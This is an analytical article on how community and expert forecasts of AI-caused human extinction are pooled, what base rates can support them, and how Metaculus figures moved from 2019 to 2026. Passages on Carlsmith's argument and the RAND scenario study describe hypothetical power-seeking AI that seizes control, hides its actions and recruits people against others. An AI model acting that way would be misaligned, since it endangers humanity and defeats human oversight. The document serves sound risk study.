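# Community Forecasts of Human Extinction from AI Before 2100 and How Stable They Are

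## What do these forecasts measure, and how are many answers turned into one?

A community forecast of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) uses a rule to combine many people's estimates into one probability. Each person estimates the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, usually before 2100.

These forecasts come from four kinds of source. On open forecasting sites such as Metaculus, anybody can enter a probability on a public question and revise it until the question closes. Tournaments bring a fixed group together for some months and reward accuracy and good argument. The best known on this topic is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It included both specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.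 Surveys give one questionnaire to a large sample, such as researchers who publish on AI, and usually draw a new sample in each round. Standing panels question the same selected people repeatedly, so a change in the number mostly reflects people changing their minds.

All of these differ from a p(doom), the informal name for one person's probability of an AI disaster. A p(doom) often has no date or stated outcome. One person's 20% may mean that everybody dies this century, and another's that humans lose control of their affairs at some point. A pooled number normally answers a written question with a threshold and a deadline. But it depends on the group and on the rule for combining its members' answers, and it can easily be a number that no member believes.

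### Four outcomes

In some of these forecasts, humanity can count as extinct while a few thousand people are still alive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the 2022 tournament counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Metaculus user lbiii (2024) set the same threshold in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* Some other questions require that nobody survives.

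In the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history qualifies. Extinction by 2100 would require a decline at least this fast, because a population that never shrank by more than 10% in any five years would still exceed 1.5 billion at the end of the century. A consistent forecaster therefore cannot give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe.

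Existential catastrophe is harder to define. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) distinguishes three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) shows that extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the other. For example, a permanent worldwide tyranny could ruin most of the future while billions of people live on. Conversely, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe if successors with comparable minds and good lives take its place.

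Forecasters need something more definite than that. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together 22 sceptical and worried forecasters in 2023, defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. Nobody will be able to check whether a collapse lasts that long, but the definition gives forecasters a specific outcome to imagine. It also excludes Ord's dystopia.

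Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, with or without mass death. The same study included a similar question about the year by which AI would have displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with an advantage over people at least as large as the one people had over other animals in 2023. Its organisers noted that not every participant would regard this as bad. It is also unclear how to classify a world in which people willingly hand their decisions to AI advisers that serve them well.

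One person can give four different answers without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks that AI might well take over running the world, that such a takeover could turn violent, and that killing the last people in remote places would be hard. She might put disempowerment by 2100 at 15%, catastrophe at 6%, existential catastrophe at 2% and extinction at 1%. Real forecasts show similar differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave 20% to catastrophe and 6% to extinction by 2100, from all causes together. Metaculus showed a wider gap in October 2025, with 1% on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (written by the user jzima, 2017) and 33% for a fall in population of at least 10% within five years. The tournament is the better evidence because the same people faced both questions,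 whereas on Metaculus about 1,800 people had answered the extinction question and 413 the other.

### Two things called a base rate

Strictly speaking, a base rate is the frequency of an event in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If 12 of the last 100 volcanoes to show a certain kind of tremor erupted within a year, those 100 volcanoes are the reference class, and the base rate for the next one is 12%.

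People discussing AI risk often misuse "base rate" to mean the value that forecasters typically give. Someone who says "the base rate for AI doom is about 5%" is usually reporting an opinion poll. Unlike a past frequency, a typical forecast is evidence of what forecasters believe, and they may or may not have evidence about the world. Treating it as a base rate can also make forecasts circular, because a newcomer who starts from 5% and adjusts it a little will give an answer near 5%, which then goes into the next average.

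*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* compares the Metaculus community's forecasts with forecasts based only on how often past questions in the same category resolved yes. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The community did much better. But this comparison needs categories with many settled questions. AI has never wiped out humanity, so any past frequency for that event has to come from a wider reference class.

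### From many answers to one

Suppose five people give these probabilities for extinction from AI by 2100: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean is the sum of the answers, 91.6%, divided by five, or about 18%.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The five answers become odds of roughly 0.001, 0.005, 0.0101, 0.111 and 4. The fifth root of their product is 0.0296, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.9%. Averaging the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), gives the same result. The five log-odds are −6.91, −5.29, −4.60, −2.20 and +1.39, and their average is −3.52, which converts back to 2.9%.

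The same five people thus "believe" 1%, 2.9% or 18%. The rules also react to different people, as a change in one answer at a time makes plain:

| Pooling rule | Original five answers | Lowest drops from 0.1% to 0.001% | Middle rises from 1% to 2% | Highest rises from 80% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Mean | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.5% | 22.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 5.3% |

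The median is the middle person's answer, so changing the other answers doesn't affect it as long as each stays on the same side of the middle. The low answers barely affect the mean, since one person's answer contributes 16 of its 18.3 points.

Theorists disagree about which rule is best. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) favours averaging log-odds where low probabilities carry information, because this gives more weight than the mean does to experts who call something very unlikely. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean, using the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. Averaging their log-odds gives about 3.2%, but on this view someone who intends to trust one of the two, and has no idea which, should average the probabilities, which gives 5.5%.

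Both can be right because they apply to different situations. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) identifies which rule suits which situation. Odds pooling is exact, for instance, when two reports repeat the same evidence. A variant called "extremizing" multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than one, which pushes the pooled forecast away from 50%. It improved scores in earlier studies of forecasting tournaments. The reasoning is that people who each hold a separate piece of the evidence would be more confident if they could combine it. With a factor of 1.5, the five answers above would pool to 0.5% instead of 2.9%. Extremizing seems hard to justify for AI extinction, because forecasters mostly read the same arguments and 50% is not a natural starting point. The wide spread of answers seems to reflect disagreement between two theories more than noisy estimates of one quantity,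 which makes the mean easier to defend than its sensitivity to one alarmed person would suggest.

The choice of aggregation method matters much less for everyday questions than for extinction, because answers about extinction span several powers of ten. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction and 0.107 for a far more elaborate aggregate that weighted each user by past performance. It retired the weighted aggregate in November 2024.

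The community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site keeps each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*-th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. It then finds the value with half of the total weight on either side. On lbiii's question, which had 76 forecasters in October 2025, the newest forecast would count over 2,000 times as much as the oldest, and the newest ten would carry just under half of the total weight. The prediction can therefore respond to news even when most forecasters never return to update their forecasts, but a small group of newcomers can also shift it.

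A pooled forecast can change even when no forecaster changes their mind. Metaculus illustrates this with an example that ignores recency weights. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. The next day Cedar forecasts 20%, and the community prediction drops to 60%. Bailey later withdraws, and it drops to 50%, although all three people still hold their original views.

### How large is a change?

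Three common measures of a change in probability are the difference in percentage points, the ratio of the two probabilities, and the difference in log-odds.

| Change | Percentage points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% | +0.4 | 5 | +1.61 |
| 1% to 2% | +1 | 2 | +0.70 |
| 50% to 51% | +1 | 1.02 | +0.04 |
| 98% to 99% | +1 | 1.01 | +0.70 |

Most people quote changes in percentage points, which can hide large relative changes in small probabilities. A forecaster who goes from 0.1% to 0.5% now thinks extinction is five times as likely, but her line looks flat on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. Rounding to whole percentages makes this worse, because "1%" can then mean anything from 0.5% to just under 1.5%, a threefold range.

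Ratios show changes between small probabilities better than percentage-point differences do, but they work poorly near 100%. A move from 98% to 99% halves the chance of survival, yet the ratio of the two forecasts is only about 1.01. Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike. They also match how evidence works in probability theory, where evidence that is twice as likely if the event is coming as if it is not adds 0.69 to anyone's log-odds, whatever their starting forecast. Percentage points are still useful for multiplying a probability by a number of lives, because the absolute difference then matters. By that measure, a move from 20% to 25% is much larger than one from 0.1% to 0.5%.

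### Stability, agreement and accuracy

A forecast is stable if it changes little between updates. Forecasters agree if their answers are close together at a given time. Probability forecasts are accurate if they match how often events happen, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Any of these can be true of a pooled forecast without the others.

If the five people above gave the same answers every year for a decade, their median would stay at exactly 1%, even though the highest answer was 800 times the lowest. Something similar happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. After eight weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%, and neither had moved far. These medians can't both be right, so a forecast's stability doesn't show that it is right.

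A community forecast can also stay steady because forecasters copy one another. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argued that, under Metaculus's scoring rules at the time, a user did better by copying the community median than by leaving a question blank. One of its authors, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought that someone who only copied the median could reach the top 100 within a few months. People who copy also tend to update rarely, which makes the pooled forecast slower to reflect new information. Their forecasts also make the crowd look more united than it is.

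The accuracy of these forecasts can't be checked until the outcomes are known, and lbiii's question closes on 1 January 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with slow feedback and no good short-term substitutes for the long-term result. Stability is only weak evidence of accuracy. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts on the site were less accurate on questions where they had moved more, but the correlation was only 0.26 and came from questions that had already resolved. A forecast can stay still because the answer was clear early on or because nothing informative has happened yet, and for extinction the second explanation is at least as likely as the first.

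## Is there a historical base rate for extinction caused by AI?

There is no direct historical base rate for extinction caused by AI, so any estimate has to rely on either how long people have survived so far or past events that resemble AI in some respect. These estimates range from under 0.01% to over 90% by 2100, and most of that range comes from choices that historical evidence can't settle.

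### What survival so far rules out

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the length of time humans have survived to put a ceiling on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and anything nobody has thought of. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk μ has been constant, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so they treat any higher risk as ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, so that ceiling is less certain. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the two million years since the genus *Homo* originated gives a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year.

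Over the roughly 73 years left before 2100, the three ceilings come to about 0.5%, 0.08% and 0.008%. The true figure could be far lower, since the record is equally consistent with a yearly risk of one in a hundred million.

The record may understate the risk of extinction, because only a species that survived long enough to develop science can study it, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in four ways. In the simplest model, a species has the same chance each year of becoming able to study its own past. Even when they made that chance extremely small, the ceilings on the extinction rate rose by less than a factor of two. This is because the few lineages that develop science in a very dangerous world mostly do so quickly, and they would look back on a short history. If species typically lasted 1,000 years and science typically took a million,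 the few that developed it would have taken about 1,000 years, so a record of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

The correction becomes large only if early science is close to impossible. If science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, we can't infer the extinction risk from the record of human survival. The authors find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, long before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe. That evidence is only suggestive, because making art requires much less knowledge than dating fossils. The extinction rate of other mammals is a better check, because their extinctions had little effect on whether humans would be around to count them. The highest estimate the authors cite for a typical mammal is about 1 in 560,000 a year, well below the two ceilings based on 200,000 years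 of human survival.

These bounds don't apply to AI, because the calculation assumes that our ancestors faced the same risk we do, and AI has existed for only the last few decades. The paper states that its bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined, and it uses nuclear weapons to show how quickly a new risk can exceed them. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. By that estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk in that year alone was over four times the highest upper bound for natural extinction risk.

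The bound does help interpret forecasts that cover all causes of extinction. Natural causes contribute at most 0.5% by 2100, and probably much less, so a forecast of 1% mainly reflects human-made risks.

### Laplace's rule after zero events

Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional way to get a probability above zero for something that has never happened. If all *n* cases so far had some feature, the rule gives a probability of (*n*+1)/(*n*+2) that the next case will have it (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). An event that has not occurred in *n* periods therefore has a 1/(*n*+2) chance of occurring in the next. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) apply this to 100 centuries without a natural extinction and get at most about 1% for the next century, though they call the calculation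 naive.

For a longer horizon, the rule gives the years ahead divided by the sum of the years behind, the years ahead and the length of one period. The table applies this to the 73 years before 2100.

| Clock starts | Period = a century | Period = a decade | Period = a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago (*Homo sapiens*) | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 years ago | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
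| 1956 (AI becomes a research field) | 30% | 48% | 51% |
| 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 41% | 84% | 94% |

The choice of time unit can double the answer when the record is short, though it hardly matters when the record is long. This is absurd, since the risk is the same whether time is counted in years or decades. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) offers a correction that removes this dependence. When no events have occurred, the correction drops the extra period from the sum, which gives 51% for the 1956 start and 95% for 2022.

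The start date is a harder problem. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the clock when the event became significantly more likely. For example, a count of years without nuclear war should not include years before two countries had the bomb. But people disagree about when AI became able to kill everybody, or whether it has. Someone who thinks it hasn't has no years to count, and the original rule then gives a 50% chance of extinction in the first period, whether that period is a day or a century.

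According to the same essay, the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. This is because it initially treats every possible probability as equally likely, so a chance of 90–91% per year gets as much weight as one of 0–1%. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that this assumption also gives zero probability to the event never happening, however long the record. Applied here, it makes extinction by AI certain eventually. The 94% in the table is not evidence of danger, because it is what the formula returns when it has almost no data.

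A more unusual method, the "doomsday argument", also needs no past cases. It treats a living person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever exist. If trillions were still to come, being born this early would be surprising, so the total is probably smaller. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) reworks the argument and concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%, which would compound to about 14% by 2100. That figure covers all causes, and it assumes that people should reason as if they were random draws.

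### Which past events resemble AI?

Some people fear that AI will drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* counts about 543 vertebrate species lost since 1900 and evaluates 29,400, which implies a loss of roughly 1.8% in 120 years. Over 73 years, that would be 1.1%, compared with about 0.015% at the natural rate. But many of the lost species each lived in one small area, while people live almost everywhere. If we count only the other human species that shared the planet with ours, the rate is close to 100%. All of them are gone, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of them out, but there are only a handful of cases and their causes are disputed.

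The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a version of this comparison in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In this version, humans control the fate of chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

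Past economic transformations are a less deadly reference class. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, quote a definition of transformative AI as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Humanity survived both, which gives a raw extinction frequency of 0% and, by Laplace's rule, a 25% chance of extinction in the next one. Two cases are too few to support either number. People also kept making the decisions throughout both revolutions, and an AI takeover would end that.

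Technological accidents are far more numerous. If someone listed 1,000 serious ones, none of which ended humanity, Laplace's rule would give about a 0.1% chance that the next one would. Turning that per-accident figure into a forecast for 2100 requires guessing how many AI accidents there will be. Carlsmith objects more fundamentally that the damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up, as a power-seeking system would.

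Failed predictions of doom offer another possible base rate. A list of 100 prophecies that the world would end contains no successes, which suggests a rate of 0%, or about 1% by Laplace's rule. But no such list could contain a success, because nobody would be left to compile it. False alarms about smaller disasters are fairer evidence, since survivors can record the predictions that come true, and Carlsmith mentions dire, mistaken predictions about nuclear weapons. He also admits to a general sense that detailed visions of the future like his own usually turn out wrong. That seems a good reason to lower a forecast somewhat, but it's unclear by how much.

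The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the search for a base rate is hopeless. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reposted in 2026, describes a spectrum of how well past experience predicts different events. Past experience is an excellent guide to a coin toss. For car accidents, the estimate might vary by 20% depending on the past data chosen, which is good enough for an insurer. Past experience is less reliable for political events, and far less so for extinction from AI. In their view, the main uncertainties are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about either.

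Narayanan and Kapoor also quote the best-known reply, from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters. His example is a possible Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015 because no country had ever left. It could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion, all of which had happened before. Tetlock extends the point to the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even these events are far less unusual than extinction from AI would be.

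Tetlock's method works for Greece because each of his reference classes contains both outcomes. Some negotiations fail and others succeed, so the class has an informative frequency. Any class made up of threats to all of humanity contains only survivals, and a class that includes extinctions has to be about some other species. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the stronger argument on the question as a whole, but their argument is weaker against parts of it. A forecaster can use how often technologies arrive when experts expect them, or how often governments act after a first disaster, without claiming a base rate for human extinction. The lack of a base rate also doesn't favour a low number, because human extinction would have no precedent even just before it happened.

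### Multiplying a chain of steps

One way to use such partial evidence is to break the event into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith's report is the standard example. It estimates the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 through the disempowerment of humanity, which differs from extinction before 2100 in both outcome and date. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises, and *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their pooled answers.

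| Step, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
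| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. People have recovered from losses on the scale of a trillion dollars (Carlsmith puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at about $770 billion), and most of the disagreement is about whether they would recover from one caused by AI. The last row before the product, whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe, is largely a question of values, as Carlsmith notes, so it isn't really a forecast.

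The superforecasters put the probability of the whole chain at 1% when they estimated it directly, five times the product of their answers for the separate steps. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because multiplying medians doesn't in general give the median of each person's product. Critics of the method would also predict such a gap, because of what they call the "multiple-stage fallacy". They say people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and avoid saying 98% even when they should, so each extra step lowers the total. The chain also leaves out catastrophes that skip a step, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for those. In defence of the method, he argues that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also recast the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, but he deliberately kept the numbers consistent,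 so this was not much of an independent test.

Every row depends on judgment. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, asked outsiders to review the argument, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects their responses. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from below 0.001% to above 77%.

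The total has not been stable either. Carlsmith published about 5% in April 2021, raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, and repeated the higher figure in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The chain still shows how much changing the probability of one step changes the total. A reader who now takes the first step for granted and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets 8% instead of 5%. Taking the second step for granted as well gives 10%.

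### Building extinction scenarios

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to avoid probabilities altogether. Their lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it. They defined extinction as the death of every human and asked only whether AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

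Nuclear weapons did not pass the test, because the world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not reach everybody or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Disease came closer, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. The team thought that a designed combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, but an AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. (To bring the population below 5,000, the threshold in many of the forecasts, it would have to kill about 99.99994% of people.) The third route was climate change. Carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, but industry could produce a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, which could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

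The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people to help it and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed. The last is necessary because the collapse of civilisation would not by itself kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point, noting that people are dispersed and that some populations depend little on modern infrastructure.

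Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not need to hurry once humans had lost control. The AI could turn some people against the rest, as the perpetrators of past genocides have done with simple weapons, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a fair answer to the claim that humans are too scattered to kill, but it gives much less support to a forecast of extinction before 2100, because an AI that can take its time may well not finish by then.

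Scenario analysis requires judgment about which scenarios to study and what powers to grant the AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected using a list of known hazards to estimate even natural risk, because nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. The problem is worse for AI, which may be better than people at finding new methods. Scenarios can produce a probability for asteroids because physics describes the impact and the geological record shows how often large ones strike. An asteroid at least five kilometres wide strikes about once in six million years, so the chance of one before 2100 is around 1 in 80,000. The RAND study has no comparable frequencies for its four requirements. A forecaster who gives each requirement a 30% chance and treats them as independent gets 0.8% for all four. If an AI that met one requirement would almost certainly meet the rest, the answer would be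 close to 30%.

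## What do open forecasting sites say, and how far have their numbers moved?

Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1% in both July 2019 and October 2025. Between those dates, their forecast ranged from 0.3% to 2%. The forecast on the site's question about AI in particular rose from 1% in January 2025 to 2% that October. On Manifold, where people bet play money, a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% in June 2026. All of these numbers can change or stay the same for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

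### Extinction from any cause

jzima's question opened on 12 November 2017. It resolves yes only if nobody is left, and one known survivor anywhere in the observable universe would make the answer no. Metaculus draws the forecast's history as a chart on the question's page, but a stored copy of the page keeps only that day's number. The history below therefore relies on two stored copies and on people who happened to write the number down. Aird (2020) entered it in a public database of existential-risk estimates. A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* quoted it during an argument about AI, apparently in 2023. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, complained that it was hard to square with other forecasts on the site, and a reader replied twelve days later with a newer value.

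| Date | Value | Forecasters | Points | Ratio | Log-odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2019 | 1% | unknown | | | | Aird |
| About 2023 | 1.4% | unknown | +0.4 | 1.4 | +0.34 | Comment on Manifold |
| 4 March 2024 | 2% | unknown | +0.6 | 1.4 | +0.36 | Informal notes |
| 22 January 2025 | 1% | 1,285 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.70 | jzima |
| Mid-July 2025 | 0.3% | unknown | −0.7 | 0.3 | −1.21 | Dickens |
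| 25 July 2025 | 0.5% | unknown | +0.2 | 1.7 | +0.51 | Reply to Dickens |
| 17 October 2025 | 1% | about 1,800 | +0.5 | 2.0 | +0.70 | jzima |

Each change is measured from the row above. The forecast has stayed within a range of 1.7 percentage points, but between March 2024 and July 2025 it fell by a factor of nearly seven, or 1.9 in log-odds. It is hard to think of any news from those sixteen months that would justify such a large fall. By October, the forecast had more than tripled from its low.

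The two July readings are also odd because they are less than two weeks apart, yet the forecast changed more between them, in log-odds, than it did between 2019 and 2023. Dickens may have copied his figure some time before he posted it, but even a month or two would be a short time for a forecast about the rest of the century to rise by two thirds.

The table has only seven readings over eight years, so it could easily miss other swings like that one. ChatGPT came out during the gap of about four years between the first two readings, so the table can't show whether its release moved the forecast. Only two rows give the number of forecasters, and none shows how many people changed their answers. The last reading is from October 2025, so the table doesn't cover any movement in autumn 2026.

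*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reports forecasts from a related set of Metaculus questions before and after ChatGPT's release, giving more weight to users with better track records. The AI outcome is a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years and at least 95% within 25, which is near-extinction and a looser standard than jzima's. Its forecast probability by 2100 rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023, a ratio of 2.2 and a log-odds change of 0.79. Over the same period, the near-extinction forecasts for engineered pathogens and nuclear war stayed at 0.07% and 0.06%.

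That comparison is the best evidence in these records that news about AI moved a forecast, since a general change of mood among the site's users should have affected all three dangers. It isn't conclusive, because the forecast for a nuclear war that kills at least 10% of humanity also rose, from 1.87% to 2.86%, and different people may have answered in 2022 and 2023.

### The question about AI

lbiii's question, which asks whether AI will cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, opened only in August 2024. Besides two stored copies, there is a value in *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, an essay from early 2025 that compares forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold.

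| Date | Value | Forecasters | Points | Ratio | Log-odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2025 | 1.0% | 44 | | | | lbiii |
| Early 2025 | 2% | unknown | +1 | 2.0 | +0.70 | *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* |
| 29 October 2025 | 2% | 76 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | lbiii |

The doubling is weak evidence of anything, because the site's weighting gave the newest seven of 44 forecasts nearly half of the total weight, so a handful of people could have caused it within a day. The 2% that followed looks steadier, because it held after the group had grown to 76. Even so, the unrounded figure could have risen from 1.6% to 2.4% in that time while the site still showed 2%. By October the AI figure was higher than the figure for extinction from all causes, although different people answered the two questions and lbiii's question allows for a few thousand survivors.

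Other Metaculus questions about AI swung further. The user will_aldred (2024) asked *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The forecast was 1.0% with 70 forecasters in an October 2024 copy from Metaculus. It was 7% in early 2025 and had fallen to 2%, with 142 forecasters, in late October 2025. The rise of 2.0 in log-odds and the fall of 1.3 are both larger than any single step in the tables above. The question closes in 2036, so its forecasters are more likely than most to see a result.

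Another Metaculus forecast also fell during 2025, the probability that an AI failure will be the cause if a catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity. It went from 40% early in the year to 27% in October, by which time the question had 433 forecasters. The two declines might mean that Metaculus users became somewhat less worried about AI that year. The AI extinction forecast shows no such change, but it is so low and so coarsely rounded that a modest decline might not be visible.

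### What a median of 1% hides

In the January 2025 copy of lbiii's question, the median forecast was 1.0% and the mean was 19.1%, so the group must have been split. If all 44 people counted equally, half of them gave about 1% or less, and the other half must have averaged at least 37% to produce that mean. Some people in the higher half probably thought that AI was more likely than not to end humanity this century.

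A gap of this kind turns up on other questions too. Tamay, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, asked whether a global climate disaster, if one happens by 2100, would reduce the population by 95% or more. The same calculation, twice the mean minus the median, gives a minimum for the more worried half of each group:

| Question | Forecasters | Median | Mean | Average of the higher half, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
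| AI reduces population below 5,000 (January 2025) | 44 | 1.0% | 19.1% | 37% |
| Extinct five years after general AI (October 2024) | 70 | 1.0% | 13.2% | 25% |
| Extinct by 2100, any cause (July 2019) | unknown | 1% | 8% | 15% |
| Climate disaster, if one occurs, kills 95% or more | 188 | 1.0% | 6.6% | 12% |

The means for the four risks differ by a factor of almost three, although the medians suggest equal concern. The climate responses suggest that a few users enter high numbers on nearly any question about the end of the world, whether from conviction or carelessness, which may also inflate the AI mean. If that habit accounts for six or seven points of the AI mean, about twelve points remain.

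Forecasters on the all-cause question also disagreed widely in January 2025. The page showed a median of 1% and a range from 0.1% to 8%. The ends of such ranges on Metaculus are quartiles, so about a quarter of the weighted forecasts were at or below 0.1% and a quarter were at or above 8%. The two ends are 4.5 apart in log-odds, more than twice the median's largest movement in six years.

Growiec and Prettner, in the April 2026 revision of their economics paper, report that the mean Metaculus estimate for "human extinction (or almost extinction)" by 2100 was 5% as of March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. They took the figure from a website that combines several Metaculus questions into a tree of possible futures. The tree tracks population falls of 10% and 95%, so a world with 400 million survivors would count. The difference between this 5% and the 1% of October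 2025 is therefore not evidence that the forecast rose fivefold. The AI share is close to the 3.39% that the track-record-weighted forecasts gave in September 2023, though the two may use different pooling methods.

### How the number can move, or freeze, without any news

Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that a question with 1,800 forecasters behaves like one with far fewer. Under the site's formula, the newest 57 or so forecasts would carry half the total weight, and the oldest 1,300 together would carry less than 0.2%.

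If thirty new forecasters had each entered 0.1% just after the January 2025 copy, they would have held about 35% of the weight. The quarter of earlier forecasts already at or below 0.1% would have held another 16%. Together they would have held just over half the weight, and the community prediction would have dropped from 1% to 0.1%.

The number of forecasters rose by about 500 between January and October 2025, after taking more than seven years to reach 1,285. The January page also advertised two forecasting contests, with prize pools of $10,000 and $25,000, and contests attract people who might put a number on a famous question and never return to it. It is unknown whether such people caused the dip in July, but a few dozen of them would have been enough. The estimates might also move without many new forecasters. Dickens quotes a forecaster called Linch, who thought a single comment had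 arguably shifted the community's estimates by about 10%.

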